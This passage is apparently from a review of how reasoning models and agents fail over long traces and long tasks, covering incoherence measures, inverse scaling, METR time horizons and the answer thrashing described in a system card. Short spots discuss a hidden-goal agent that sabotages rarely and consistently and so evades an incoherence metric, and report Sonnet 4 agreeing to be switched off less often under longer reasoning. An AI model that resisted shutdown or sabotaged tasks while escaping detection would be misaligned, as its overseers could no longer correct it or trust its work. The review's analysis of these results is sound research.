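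### Signs of failure in traces of equal length

Wrong traces can differ from right ones in more than length. *Know When to Stop* sorted 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 for each of 30 AIME problems, into five bands by word count. Within each band, wrong traces more often derived the same number three or more times than right ones did. They also contained somewhat more phrases such as "which is impossible".

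Length alone therefore doesn't explain these signals, but problem difficulty still could. Each band mixes all 30 problems, and models may recheck and contradict themselves more on the harder ones. With 32 attempts per problem, the researchers could have compared right and wrong traces for the same problem.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusted for question, model and trace length together, and found that wrong attempts contained more hedging on one task and more repeated phrases on the other. Neither signal was reliably higher on both tasks, so a monitor built on one of them might not work on other tasks.

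### Longer and shorter attempts at the same question

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues had ten reasoning models answer 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions 16 times each. To compare attempts at the same question, they subtracted the question's average length and accuracy from each attempt's values. For most models, shorter attempts were more often right. The link was most consistent on hard mathematics questions and mixed on easy ones.

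Looping at low temperatures may explain part of this, because the 16 attempts for nine of the ten models used a mix of four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.

The share of steps that a model abandoned predicted errors better than length did. To measure it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. In all ten models, attempts with a larger share of abandoned steps were more often wrong. Choosing whichever of 64 attempts had the smallest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5% to 13% compared with a random choice. This shows only that the measure predicts errors, because choosing among finished attempts doesn't change any of them, though Feng and colleagues call it causal evidence.

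Their editing experiment is better evidence of a cause. They cut a failed branch out of traces that had reached wrong answers and had the model continue from there. When they removed the last failed branch, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 9.7% to 23.8% for R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for gpt-oss-120B. Removing the first failed branch instead raised the share by more than 8 percentage points for each model. In three of these four comparisons, replacing the branch with a short summary produced most of the gain, so the harm seems to come mainly from the written-out attempt and not from the information that it failed. Removing a branch changes both length and content, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Cutting an equally long stretch of sound reasoning for comparison would have helped to do so.

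The effect of length may also depend on how hard the question is for the model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, grouped mathematics problems by how often small Qwen3 models solved them. On problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of that problem's correct answers and lower for shorter or longer answers. Length mattered little on easier and harder problems. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because accuracy near 0% or 100% has little room to vary.

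### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether longer reasoning changes the kind of mistakes a model makes. Their study came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic and uses a standard statistical split:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

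error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions / sum of error over all questions

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. The table uses the Brier score, one of the study's measures of error. If each attempt picks a single option, the error is twice the share of wrong answers. The variance is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the four options, and bias² is the error minus the variance.

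| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

If a model gives four right answers out of ten, its error-incoherence is higher when the wrong answers vary than when they are all the same. The measure also tends to rise with accuracy. A model that is right nine times out of ten and always makes the same mistake has an error-incoherence of 90%.

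Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. The tests included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers varied the example questions in the prompt, so the variance includes each model's sensitivity to those examples.

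Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Question difficulty could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question by median length. On GPQA, errors were much more incoherent in the longer half. The same was true on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions. Accuracy barely differed between the halves.

On these tests, longer attempts were not much more likely to be wrong, but their wrong answers were harder to predict. This doesn't necessarily contradict Feng and colleagues, because a small difference in accuracy can be statistically significant across thousands of traces.

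Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made a model's answers less consistent, larger budgets should have done so too. It seems more likely that something else, such as a confused start, makes an attempt both long and unpredictable. The researchers suggest that larger budgets improve backtracking and error correction, but the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

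Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduced incoherence much more. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged the predicted probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example with scattered wrong answers, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.18 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. An agent often can't use this method because it can't undo its actions and try again.

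Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent, but their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so.

### Criticism of the measure and the authors' replies

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the study's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By the study's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the results on model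 size were mixed and that the conclusions about misalignment didn't follow from the experiments.

A co-author of the study agreed that the term "incoherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The co-author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment.

Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologized for a hastily written blog post about the study but defended the paper, calling the link between task length and incoherence "extremely robust". Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

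That is true only if the model misbehaves often. An agent that sabotages one task in ten, always in the same way, would have an error-incoherence of 90%, as in the last row of the table. High incoherence therefore doesn't rule out a hidden goal that a model rarely acts on.

The measure also doesn't capture whether a single trace is orderly. Two orderly traces can reach different answers, and a model can fall into the same loop every time. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about coherence breakdown.

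*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the interpretation of the median split. On many questions, a long plausible argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. The correlation between length and variation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that models lose control as they reason.

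*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines three problems. A model may lose track of information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the incoherence in long traces. It suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears, but reports no results. Fu's group found that repeating formatting instructions near the end of a trace fixed only some of the failures.

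In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues still call the results "a piece of evidence" that failures may resemble accidents. They also note that their method needs tasks with a well-defined correct outcome, which limits what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

### Setting the length from outside

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, compared reasoning lengths requested in the prompt with lengths the models chose themselves. In the controlled version, the prompt set a reasoning budget, sometimes with phrases such as "think harder". In the natural version, they ranked five attempts at each question from shortest to longest.

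The researchers designed tasks on which more reasoning might hurt performance. In the counting tasks, the model reads, for example, that you have an apple and an orange, followed by irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and then has to answer how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. In zebra puzzles, it works out from a list of clues which properties belong together. The table gives the main results for Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1.

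| Task | More reasoning requested | Longer attempts by the model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved; R1 was stable | Opus 4 fell less; R1 was stable |
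| Predicting grades, no examples | Opus 4 got worse; other models varied | Mostly flat or noisy |
| Predicting grades, with examples | Little change for most models | Little change for most models |
| Zebra puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; o3 was noisy | All three got worse |

Opus 4's results on the counting tasks are good evidence that more reasoning can cause errors, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and kept the questions the same. But the lowest setting switched reasoning off, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from turning reasoning on rather than from lengthening it.

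R1's results show why natural variation in length can mislead. On counting problems that included irrelevant mathematics, its longest attempts were far less accurate than its shortest, but asking for more reasoning didn't produce a similar drop. Attempts in which R1 treated the mathematics as relevant were probably both longer and more often wrong.

On the grades task, longer reasoning led Opus 4 to rely less on study hours, by far the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with known grades largely prevented this. In the longest natural traces on zebra puzzles, the model often tested every possible arrangement and questioned deductions it had already made.

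More reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic problems. It also had little consistent effect on most of the safety questions, though Sonnet 4's rate of agreeing to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. Gema and colleagues looked specifically for tasks on which longer reasoning makes performance worse, so their results show that this can happen but not how often.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, added "Wait" whenever one of three small models distilled from R1 was about to stop reasoning. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Accuracy also rose and then fell on the other mathematics sets they tested.

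Their explanation is that extra reasoning spreads out a model's answers. In a simplified version, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with spread σ. The reward follows another bell curve with width σᵣ, and the centers of the two curves are a distance d apart. The expected reward is then

1 / √(2π(σᵣ² + σ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σᵣ² + σ²)))

With a reward width of σᵣ = 1 and an average answer d = 3 from the target, the expected reward is 0.030 when the spread of answers is σ = 1, 0.080 at σ = 3 and 0.038 at σ = 10. A moderate spread helps because some answers land near the target, while a larger spread sends most of them elsewhere. If the average answer is already on target, extra spread lowers the reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion. In the smallest model, they found that answers became more varied as they added more "Wait"s.

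This explains the later decline better than the early gain. At 82.2% accuracy, most answers are right, so making them more varied should lose more right answers than it gains. To reach 87.3%, the model had to turn at least 29% of its wrong answers into right ones, which random variation is unlikely to do on problems with numerical answers. Some of the gain probably comes from the model correcting its errors. Some may come from letting it finish, because the researchers produced the shortest traces on these curves by cutting the reasoning off.

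Adding "Wait" made answers vary more, while the larger budgets tested by Hägele and colleagues slightly reduced variation. The models differed, and so did the methods of extending reasoning. Adding "Wait" pushes a model to continue after it has tried to stop, whereas a budget setting may change how it reasons from the start. Splitting the same number of tokens among several independent traces and taking a majority vote avoided the decline in accuracy. Ghosal and colleagues found that, with 16,000 tokens, this method gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one extended trace.

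Training can also change length, but with side effects. When He and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 models for longer answers, later increases in length came with more repetition. Qwen3-4B's output shrank at first when they rewarded shorter answers, then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* or *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* on the leading models of late 2026. The experiments by He and colleagues are from September 2026, but their largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

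### Bad starts

Even among attempts at the same question, an early mistake can make an attempt both longer and more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a model's attempts start well, take 5,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half start with a wrong assumption, take 15,000 tokens and are right 20% of the time. The short attempts are four times as likely to be right, but stopping the long attempts at 5,000 tokens wouldn't correct the assumption.

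Setting the length from outside avoids this problem, but researchers can't add length without adding content. The effect depends on what the model writes in the extra tokens, such as a new doubt, another attempt or a repetition.

A better experiment would resume the same unfinished trace many times, choosing at random each time whether to ask for an answer immediately or let the model continue for another 5,000 tokens. Researchers would run this separately on traces with and without an early mistake. If continuing lowered accuracy even on traces without an early mistake, further reasoning would itself be causing errors. If accuracy on those traces stayed the same or rose, early mistakes would be a better explanation for why long attempts fail more often.

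## Agent benchmarks on how success falls as tasks get longer

Nearly all the traces discussed so far consist of text that the model wrote itself. An agent's trace also contains outside text, because the model can write tool calls (commands or requests). Software carries out each call, and the result is added to the context before the model continues. The surrounding software, or harness, also controls what stays in the context and when a run ends.

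Text from outside the model can help an agent notice mistakes. A failed test, for example, provides evidence that the model couldn't get by rereading its own reasoning. But some actions can't be undone, and long tool results push old instructions out of the context sooner.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many actions a task requires, how large the model's context window is, and whether information survives from one step or session to the next. For example, a model with a short context window can get through a long task if its harness summarizes as it goes.

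If every step carries the same risk of failure, the chance of success falls by the same factor with each added step. Results from recent benchmarks differ on whether agents follow this pattern, do worse or do better.

### A constant risk per step

*How Fast Do Agents Rot* (Mittal, 2026) analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. Three of the tasks are keeping several account balances up to date, following one variable through many assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent must use tools to reach a node a given number of hops along a hidden chain, where inspecting a node reveals only the next one.

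Most of the models were old by 2026 standards, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Mittal compared a geometric curve with a straight line and a sudden threshold, and the geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The decline was most severe on the tool task:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
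| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

These declines don't look geometric. If the risk of failure per hop were constant, a model that succeeds 87% of the time at 8 hops should succeed about 75% of the time at 16, but Qwen2.5-72B succeeded only 13% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops than at 4. Every figure is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per entry. With so few runs, chance explains some of the irregularity, but hardly the gap between the expected 75% and the observed 13%.

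Miscounting may have contributed, as it did in the corridors of SokoBench, because the agent has to stop after the right number of hops. Formatting mistakes may also have contributed. In 21% of runs, the model wrote at least one turn that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

In the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal concludes that the risk of a first mistake rises during a run, which would contradict the constant risk that a geometric curve assumes. But these figures include steps after the first mistake. If an account balance is wrong at step 5, later balances will usually be wrong too, so accuracy can fall even if the risk of a first mistake stays the same. To show that this risk rises, Mittal would need the error rate at each step among runs that were correct up to that step.

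The study's projections to other benchmarks don't match the method described. Mittal says they apply the geometric formula to the average reliability per step, 0.61, and gives success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The higher figures may come from calculating a curve for each combination of model and task and then averaging the curves, since a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high. If so, they describe a mixture of easy and hard cases and don't predict how an agent of average reliability would do.

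### Evidence for a faster decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report that agents' success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant risk of failure would imply. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and longer. Average success in these groups was 76%, 60%, 51% and 52%, so the models did about as well on tasks over two hours as on those of 30 minutes to two hours.

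The claim of a faster decline is based on two of the weaker models. Khanal and colleagues treat a medium task as twice as long as a short one, and a long task as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If the risk of failure were constant, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long ones, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo completed 12% of the medium tasks, when a constant risk would have meant 29%.

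Across all ten models, however, the same calculation underestimates success on the long tasks for eight, including Mistral Nemo. If the longest tasks count as eight times as long as the short ones, a constant risk predicts an average success rate of 29%, but the observed average was 52%.

The multipliers are also hard to justify. A 75-minute task takes a person 30 times as long as a 2.5-minute task. With a multiplier of 30, the model that did best on short tasks would be predicted to complete about 21% of long tasks, but it completed 79%.

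How long a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many actions an agent needs to complete it. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person the same time require 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in programming but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

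The researchers argue that errors compound, citing runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of its task. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

They also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent loses track of its task and acts incoherently. Their detector raises an alarm when the entropy of the last five tool calls, a measure of how varied they are, exceeds 1.711 bits. This requires at least four different tools. The detector could therefore flag an agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but it would miss one that keeps repeating the same call. This probably explains why two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13% of the longest tasks.

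### Evidence for a slower decline

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that agents do better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on simulated business systems. The agents worked through APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data or actions from one another. In one task, a nightly data transfer fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, find the right source, and report the current reading and its reference number. The researchers built 13 simulated worlds, most of which link 20 such subtasks.

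GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If failures were independent, it should have completed 35% (0.949²⁰) of the chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. This figure includes two worlds in which no model completed the full chain, possibly because the instructions left out steps that the grader checked. Without those two worlds, GPT-5.5 completed 88.9%, and all 19 models averaged 74%, compared with a predicted 41%.

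Part of the gap arises because the grading doesn't check every subtask. The agent receives a single goal based on the last subtask and passes if it achieves that goal and meets any earlier conditions the goal depends on, so it can skip some subtasks. Successful runs on chains of 20 used a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Given GPT-5.5's success rate on single subtasks, 72.7% is about what it would score on six independent subtasks, and 88.9% is about what it would score on two.

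Correlated skill may explain some of the rest. An agent that handles a world's early subtasks well is likely to handle the later ones well too. Suppose an agent fails each of 20 subtasks in 5% of its runs. It completes all 20 in 36% of runs if the failures are independent, but in 95% if they all fall in the same runs. Wan and colleagues suggest both explanations but don't measure how much each contributes. Requiring agents to complete every subtask would help separate them.

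In the nine remaining worlds, 219 of 855 runs on chains of 20 failed. In 169 of the failed runs (77%), the agent had put the system into the correct state but submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. Of these 169 runs, 167 came from two worlds, so the cause may be something about those tasks rather than agents losing track of what the user had asked for.

In the other seven worlds, agents completed about 92% of the chains of 20 subtasks, almost the same as their rate on single subtasks. Greater length therefore made agents much less reliable only in a few worlds, where they failed most of the time.

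The models differed more in consistency than in their best performance. Depending on the model, they succeeded at least once in five attempts on 85% to 92% of tasks, and in all five attempts on 42% to 86%. An agent working on live systems may not get a second attempt, so consistency matters more there.

### When shortening the context helps

Developers often delete old text from an agent's context to save money, which might also remove mistakes and distractions. Mittal tested this on the three tasks without tools by giving models the same operations with a shortened history, and success fell faster as the number of steps grew. Each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. But in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, showing a model only recent turns helped.

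Both results make sense if the effect of deleting text depends on whether later steps need it. A running sum requires only the last total, but in Mittal's account task the agent may need a balance that last changed 20 turns ago. In the variable task, many irrelevant assignments may separate the value from the final question.

Mittal's shortened history carried some information forward, so this explanation works only if that information was sometimes incomplete or wrong. If it is right, shortening should do the least harm in the string-editing task, where the current string and the next instruction are enough to continue. Mittal combined the results of the three tasks, but the raw data are public, so other researchers can check this.

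Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment can't establish this because shortening the history also removes useful information. Adding neutral text between steps would be a cleaner test. When Mittal presented all the operations in a single message, success declined at about the same rate as with one operation per turn, so the back-and-forth format is probably not the main cause.

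Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that replacing an agent's history with its own notes worked better than just allowing more steps. In *UltraHorizon*, their benchmark of very long tasks, agents could write notes. When the history approached the limit of the context window, the harness cleared it and prompted the agent to continue from its notes.

Khanal and colleagues also let agents take notes, but kept the full history and inserted the notes at every turn. This didn't improve any of the ten models' results on long tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. Notes may therefore work better as a replacement for the history than as an addition to it, though the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

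### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons cover longer and more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and the set later grew to about 230. Researchers first measure or estimate how long a person takes to complete each task. According to a March note by METR (2026), each agent then typically makes eight attempts at a task, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

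P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. With β = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, an agent completes 80% of three-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent itself may be much faster or slower.

Cotra recalls that the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By November it had grown to about a working week, and Faisal reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Agents that always collapsed after 16 steps would not have such long horizons, so Mittal's results on the tool task probably reflect older models or the task itself.

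A January post by METR (2026) noted that the earlier test had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and a February progress report by METR (2026) called the task set nearly saturated. When agents pass almost every task, the data no longer show the task length at which success falls to 50%. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

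Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Individual time horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

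Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

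Everyday work may be harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with METR time horizons that Naam inferred from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure these horizons itself.

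### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This half-life model fits METR's original data reasonably well. Success might fall this way if long tasks consist of many steps, each of which could end the attempt.

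Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with task length. It can be written as

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's half-life. The hazard falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard probably isn't constant and gave about 0.6 as the typical κ for agents.

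The table shows what these values would mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| κ | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 31% | Under 0.1 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower κ means higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. The curve gives an absurd 99% horizon for people, a sign that it can't be trusted so far from the data.

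Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, each doing better for seven of the 14 models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's. Testing which curve is right at high reliability would take a very large number of easy tasks, because failures on those tasks are rare. A company that needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore can't reliably work out from the 50% horizon how long a task the agent can handle.

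Hamilton finds the falling hazard reassuring and suggests that agents get better as they work. METR's data can't show this because they record whether an attempt failed but not when. The hazard comes from comparing success rates across tasks of different lengths, so its fall may reflect only a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as in the example in the section on theories of error. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

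### What goes wrong in long runs

*UltraHorizon* requires agents to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, an agent moves over a grid of letters and must work out what each letter does. One letter, for example, gives a point only on odd-numbered visits. The heaviest runs average more than 400 tool calls and 200,000 tokens. People outscored all five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

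Luo and colleagues attribute the failures partly to gaps in basic skills and partly to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or habit and doesn't revise it. As evidence of locking, they show that GLM-4.5's tokens became more predictable during a run. But an agent's text also becomes more predictable when it keeps using the same format for its tool calls or learns how its environment works.

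To test the effect of length, the researchers gave GLM-4.5 grids with one to five hidden rules. Its score fell from 34.4% with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five, and they concluded that the agent struggled to sustain its reasoning over longer tasks. Each rule was worth 20 points, and the scores are percentages of the available points. GLM-4.5 earned about 6.9 points with one rule and about 5.6 with two, three, four or five, so beyond two rules the percentage fell only because the maximum rose.

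Giving the agent more steps didn't reliably help. On the grid, GLM-4.5's score peaked at 7.3 points with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. The harness discarded the oldest messages once a run exceeded 200 messages, so the agent may have lost some early observations in the longer runs.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on HORIZON, a benchmark of tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that can complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make a task count as longer. As tasks got longer, success fell gradually at first and then sharply, with the sharp drop starting at a length that depended on the kind of task.

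They sorted the failures into seven types. Four also occur on short tasks: misjudging the environment, misunderstanding the instruction, making a false assumption and planning badly. The table gives examples of the other three, which occur mainly on long tasks.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores a condition that is still in its context | It filters for new products, then puts a refurbished one in the cart |
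| Memory limitation | The information has dropped out of the context | It scrolls through a list of contributors and loses the earlier counts |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake | It leaves deleted records in one table and bases every later analysis on it |

A larger context window or better notes could help an agent that has lost information, but they might not help one that fails to follow a condition still in its context.

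Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their overall figures only partly support this, because forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures.

The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned most of them, and its agreement with one person on 40 failed runs had a kappa score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two human experts who labeled 40 runs agreed less, with a kappa of 0.61. Some disagreement is unavoidable because one failure can cause another. For instance, an agent may choose a bad plan because it has forgotten a condition.

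## Reports from deployed models and long autonomous runs

Developers and users also publish accounts of failures in training or ordinary use. A single transcript can prove that a failure happens and show what it looks like, but it can't show how often it happens. Counting complaints doesn't give a rate either, because a hundred complaints about endless reasoning could come from a thousand requests or a billion.

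### Advice on sampling

Some of the earliest reports are in developers' instructions. DeepSeek listed endless repetition among the problems of R1-Zero and gave it as one reason for adding supervised training to R1. This evidently didn't solve the problem, because the model card for *DeepSeek-R1* recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". In its documentation, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, recommends 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode and tells users not to use greedy decoding, again because of endless repetitions. These recommendations fit the experiments in which looping was most common at low temperatures.

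The right sampling settings depend on the model. According to Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, DeepSeek now recommends a temperature of 1.0, and lower temperatures can make the reasoning trace collapse. DeepSeek also recommends turning off nucleus sampling, which could otherwise exclude the end-of-thinking token.

For quantized models, Qwen suggests a presence penalty of 1.5. This subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared, whether it appeared once or many times. Chen and Wang's calculations showed that a fixed penalty may be too small to break a loop once the model gives the next token a probability close to 1. It may still help before that point.

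Users have reported repetition that the recommended settings didn't stop. In a discussion titled *repetition*, a user of Qwen3-30B-A3B describes phrases that recurred across many role-play messages, even with the presence penalty. Recurring phrases in a story are a different fault from a loop in a reasoning trace. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the model card for a later Qwen model recommended different settings in two places.

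In early 2026, users of Google's Gemini 3 complained of endless thinking steps and thinking that exceeded its token limit. One suggested fix was to set the temperature to 1.0. Such complaints rarely include enough detail to show whether the fault is in the model, the settings or the surrounding software.

### Answer thrashing

Developers can see more than users because they have the full traces and can look inside the model. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety and capabilities, Anthropic describes a failure it calls answer thrashing, in which the model goes back and forth between two answers.

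In the published example, the model calculates the area S of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, so S is 24. It works this out correctly several times but writes 48 each time it states the answer. It notices the error, apologizes, writes 48 again, and says that a demon must have possessed it. In its last lines, it derives 24 once more and then gives 48 as the final answer.

Anthropic traced this to a wrong answer key, which caused training to reward the model for answering 48. Researchers found a feature (a recurring pattern of activity inside the model) that promoted the answer 48 and was already active while the model read the question. The model had apparently memorized 48, while its reasoning kept producing a different answer.

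In this case, the conflict existed before the model wrote its first token and made the trace long, though a reader who saw only the transcript might conclude that the model lost control because the trace had gone on too long. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys. It didn't see such distressed wavering in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

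The card also reports that a feature linked to panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning attempts. This isn't the rate of answer thrashing, because the feature was also active in many long traces in which the model expressed no distress.

In another transcript, Opus 4.6 is stuck rather than conflicted. It tries to evaluate an integral I, but its substitutions lead back to the equation I = I, and it writes that it has found another tautology.

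The card also describes a kind of overthinking in one agent evaluation, where the model kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. In a survey of 16 technical employees at Anthropic, respondents said that in ordinary work the model struggled to revise its plans when it got new information and to maintain context across large codebases. Some also said that it could finish a week's work in less than a day with some human help. These comments date from early 2026, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

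### A simulated vending machine

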